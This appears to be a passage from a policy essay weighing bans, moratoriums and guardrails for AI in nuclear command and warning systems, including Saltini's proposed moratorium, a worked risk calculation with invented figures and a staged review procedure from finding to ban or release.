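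The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* puts maintenance software that models how warheads age among the lower-risk uses, but warns that an insecure model could leak technical data about nuclear weapons. That risk calls for good security rather than a ban, which would do little to make a mistaken launch less likely.

Whether to ban a use of AI or manage it also depends on a country's forces. Lin points out that a state without land-based missiles in silos would not need to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous. A country that plans to launch within minutes might therefore need to ban a warning program that a country able to wait could use with guardrails.

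### The precautionary argument

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people and could not be undone, and nobody can measure in advance how much a new tool adds to the risk. Most benefits of AI will still be available in a few years. The precautionary argument is that a state should therefore keep AI out of launch decisions until there is good evidence that it is safe. Shanahan, who favours this approach, says the standard for accuracy and reliability in nuclear operations is "absolute".

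The main argument against waiting is that it is safe only if the present arrangement is safe. Ford would compare AI with the rushed process a president would face today, not with an ideal one. Even Kimball, who wants strict limits on AI, says the world is already vulnerable to irrational behaviour by the few people who can order a nuclear strike. If a program would prevent more mistaken launches than it caused, banning it would raise the risk of one.

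A calculation with invented figures shows when banning an AI program is safer than using it. Suppose the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 percent a year without the program. Officials think there is an 80 percent chance that the program would halve this risk and a 20 percent chance that it would make the risk five times as high. The expected risk with the program is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 percent a year, so a ban is safer even though the program would probably help. If officials were 95 percent confident that the program would help, the expected risk would fall to about 0.7 percent and a ban would be more dangerous. The two options are equally risky when confidence is about 89 percent.

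The calculation supports caution when the harm from a bad result would far exceed the benefit of a good one, but it also shows that precaution cannot settle every case. Officials can often become more confident without accepting the danger by running a program alongside the existing system, hiding its output from the warning officers, and comparing its judgments with theirs. Such a trial would show how often the program errs, but exercises would be needed to show how officers would behave if they could see its output.

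Human fallibility is also a better argument for helping people than for replacing them. Copies of one program will make the same mistake in every warning centre, whereas two officers on different shifts may make different ones. Shanahan accepts that people will always be highly fallible but denies that AI must be the answer. The case for precaution is therefore strongest against a tool that removes an existing check, and weaker against one that only adds a check.

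### When no single use deserves a ban

Any rule that judges tools individually is hard to apply when the danger comes from a combination of them. A reviewer who rejects the latest tool may be blaming it for a problem that earlier ones helped to create. The difficulty grows as tools are added, because each new tool could interact with every existing one. A sixth tool creates five new pairs that could interact, while a twenty-first creates twenty.

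Officials could limit which AI tools are used together. In the invented wargame results for alarm classification and intelligence summaries, launches rose sharply only when teams had both tools. Banning either one would remove most of the extra danger, so officials could keep the more useful one, or keep both but stop the warning centre from receiving the summaries. Saltini and Pan's proposed limit on total launch risk could also require a state to give up a use that would be acceptable alone.

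Keeping one channel free of AI protects even against combinations that nobody has identified, which a limit on particular combinations cannot do. In the European Leadership Network's exercises, participants asked for separate early-warning systems that did not rely on the same AI data. A rule requiring an AI-free channel would have to define AI, since some of the software in radar stations is decades old. Saltini's distinction between programs that follow written rules and those based on deep learning would be a workable starting point, because rule-based programs are easier to trace.

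The rule could also specify a result instead of a design. Saltini and Pan cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device. A similar rule for nuclear warning might require that an officer receive one sensor reading that AI has not processed at least three minutes before leaders have to decide. Evaluators could test this by timing an exercise.

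The broadest option is to suspend further integration. This is useful when an exercise reveals a danger that nobody can explain, because officials can stop adding tools before they know the cause. But a suspension leaves existing faults in place and may delay a program that would correct them, so it should allow security repairs and last only as long as an investigation needs. An AI-free channel is the better permanent rule because it doesn't depend on predicting which tools will interact.

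### Saltini's moratorium

A moratorium suspends a use without ruling it out for good. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) proposed one for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The threshold for suspending a use depends on features of the model, such as its transparency and reliability, on where the state would use it, and on how independently it would act. Saltini sorts the uses into four levels.

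| Impact | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the condition of systems, choosing communication routes, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying launch preparations or targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

The moratorium would keep large language models and other large general-purpose models out of the areas with the highest risk. States would still have to devise a scoring system, because the report gives no way to weigh poor reliability in one respect against good performance in another. Some uses also span two impact levels, such as a program that both analyses sensor data (moderate impact) and identifies launch preparations (high impact). The levels do not cover a language model used in an intelligence office outside NC3.

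It is also unclear when the moratorium would end. Under the report's proposal, it would last until the models are entirely interpretable, meaning that people can understand how they reach their results, and until developers have solved the models' technical risks. According to the publisher's summary, Saltini would end it once states agree on a comprehensive risk framework. VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3*, a Vienna research centre's account of her views, adds that the framework must first be rigorously evaluated.

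These conditions could lead to very different policies. In her 2025 brief, Saltini wrote that no technique could make large, complex models interpretable without sacrificing some performance. If that remains true, the first condition would turn the moratorium into a lasting ban on the most capable models. Agreement on a framework could end the moratorium before anyone had tested the model a state planned to use. Lifting it one use at a time, after a specific model had passed tests for that use, would avoid both problems.

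Saltini and Pan later criticised rules that exclude certain types of advanced AI, arguing that these rules, like promises of human control, do not guarantee any level of safety. Even so, a temporary moratorium makes sense while evaluators develop the tests.

### What bans cost

A ban limited to NC3 would miss much of the danger. Ford is more worried about AI in conventional war between nuclear powers than in NC3, and Su and colleagues assess AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons as a separate risk. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the enemy also used those satellites for its nuclear forces, it could see the attack as a threat to those forces, even though AI had no role in nuclear command. A ban on all such systems would cover much of modern warfare, and few states would accept it.

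A ban can also lead people to use AI without approval. An analyst with no approved language model might paste a few paragraphs into an unapproved one to meet a deadline, and would then have a reason to hide it. There is no public evidence that this has happened in nuclear command, but government agencies already use language models for other work. For intelligence summaries, an approved tool that labels and logs its output could therefore be safer than a ban that people ignore.

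The objection that a ban binds only those who comply is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. Lin thinks states are very unlikely to agree to give up AI that could help them destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, because they could not verify the agreement and would lose useful capabilities. Saltini and Pan add that a state that feels inferior to its rivals may accept more risk to catch up. But a state can protect itself by not automating its own launch decisions, even without an agreement. If a rival automates, copying it would add a second source of accidents without removing the first.

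### What management costs

Managing a use of AI instead of banning it can make the risk seem normal. Officials may allow a program for one purpose, find that it causes no trouble, and gradually accept uses they would have rejected at first. Ford cites press reports that Israeli personnel sometimes acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a program that proposed targets in Gaza. According to another report, an operator of the American Project Maven could approve 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Ford says he cannot judge these reports from outside and that both systems may work extremely well. Still, a rule that requires human approval would permit either speed.

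Many guardrails also rely on self-assessment. A government under pressure to deploy a tool can rate itself generously on a checklist such as the European Leadership Network's (2024). Kimball thinks national policies, which can change, are inadequate and wants states to send their regular reports to a standing international group of experts, which could also consider further limits. The group would at least hear each government's account of its safeguards, though it might not see the evidence.

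Assessments can also become outdated. *AI, Nuclear Risks, and the NPT*, a commentary from the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy (LCNP), argues that states are deploying new capabilities faster than anyone can assure their safety. In 2021, for example, NTI's paper rated AI for decision support as relatively low risk and probably stabilising, provided further research reduced the technical risks. Since then, language models prone to hallucination have become widely available, and the Federation of American Scientists memo now places decision support among the uses with significantly higher stakes.

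### The disarmament objection

Kimball supports limits on AI but argues that they do not remove the main danger. States that rely on nuclear deterrence must convince others that they are willing to use nuclear weapons, and if deterrence fails, there is no guarantee that the war will stay limited. He wants nuclear-armed states to declare that their weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. As a first step, the five nuclear-weapon states would freeze their numbers of strategic launchers. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, and China has an estimated 550, counting empty silos.

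The objection is right that even perfect control of AI would not make nuclear weapons safe, since Barrett and colleagues estimated a substantial risk of inadvertent war from a model without any AI. But it does not show that limits on AI are futile. Disarmament negotiations have stalled, while military agencies are choosing software now. A ban on automated launch would not prevent a later reduction in weapons, and Kimball himself asks for both.

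Vaddi suggests that AI might also help states manage with fewer nuclear weapons. If a conventional drone could wait near a mobile missile launcher and destroy it, the United States would not have to reserve a nuclear weapon for that target. But the launcher's owner might respond by building more missiles or preparing to fire them sooner. A reduction on one side could therefore make a crisis more dangerous, unless both sides agreed to limit such weapons.

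### From a finding to a ban or release

Most uses that need guardrails will raise doubts at some point. A government can deal with them in a fixed order:

1. **Finding.** A risk model or wargame suggests that a tool, or a combination of tools, makes a mistaken launch more likely. Reviewers check the assumptions and repeat the calculation or a few games. They do not need proof at this stage, only a plausible path to a launch.
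2. **Provisional limit.** An official who does not run the programme imposes the narrowest limit that breaks the path, such as disconnecting two programs. The limit has an end date, and it does not remove any older safeguard. The software can continue to run where its output cannot influence a decision.
3. **Further test.** An independent team tests the whole warning chain with and without the tool. It sets the standard for passing before it sees any results.
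4. **Ban or release.** The government releases the tool if people stop false warnings at least as well with it as without it, and do not miss more real ones. It bans the tool or the combination if the danger remains after the team has tried reasonable safeguards. If the test is inconclusive, the limit stays and the government sets a date for another test.
5. **Reopening.** A new model version, a new connection or a change in how officers use the tool starts the review again. New evidence can also lift a ban, except on automated launch, where no feasible test could supply enough of it.

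In Orvia, a wargame might have shown that officers usually confirmed a warning when the forecasting and image programs agreed. The ministry could have disconnected both programs from the warning software within a day, while analysts elsewhere kept using them. A test with data from outside the ministry's simulations would have revealed the fault the two programs shared. The ministry could have reconnected the image program after retraining it on different data, and permanently banned the connection that fed intelligence summaries into attack warnings.

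The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. Suppose officers normally pass on 5 percent of false warnings, and a new tool raises this to 10 percent. Evaluators would need about 435 false warnings with the tool and another 435 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. With only 40 of each, they would expect about four mistakes with the tool and two without it, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The government would then release the tool if critics had to prove it was dangerous, but would keep the limit if sponsors had to prove it was safe.

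For warning, targeting and any other use that could lead to a launch within minutes, the agency that wants to adopt or keep the tool should bear the burden of proof. It has access to the software and the data, and wrongly deciding in its favour could be irreversible. For maintenance and other uses that leave time to correct errors, critics should first have to show a plausible path to a launch. If a tool already in service has been shown to reduce false alarms, officials who want to remove it permanently should have to compare the system with and without it, because removing it could also cause a mistaken launch.
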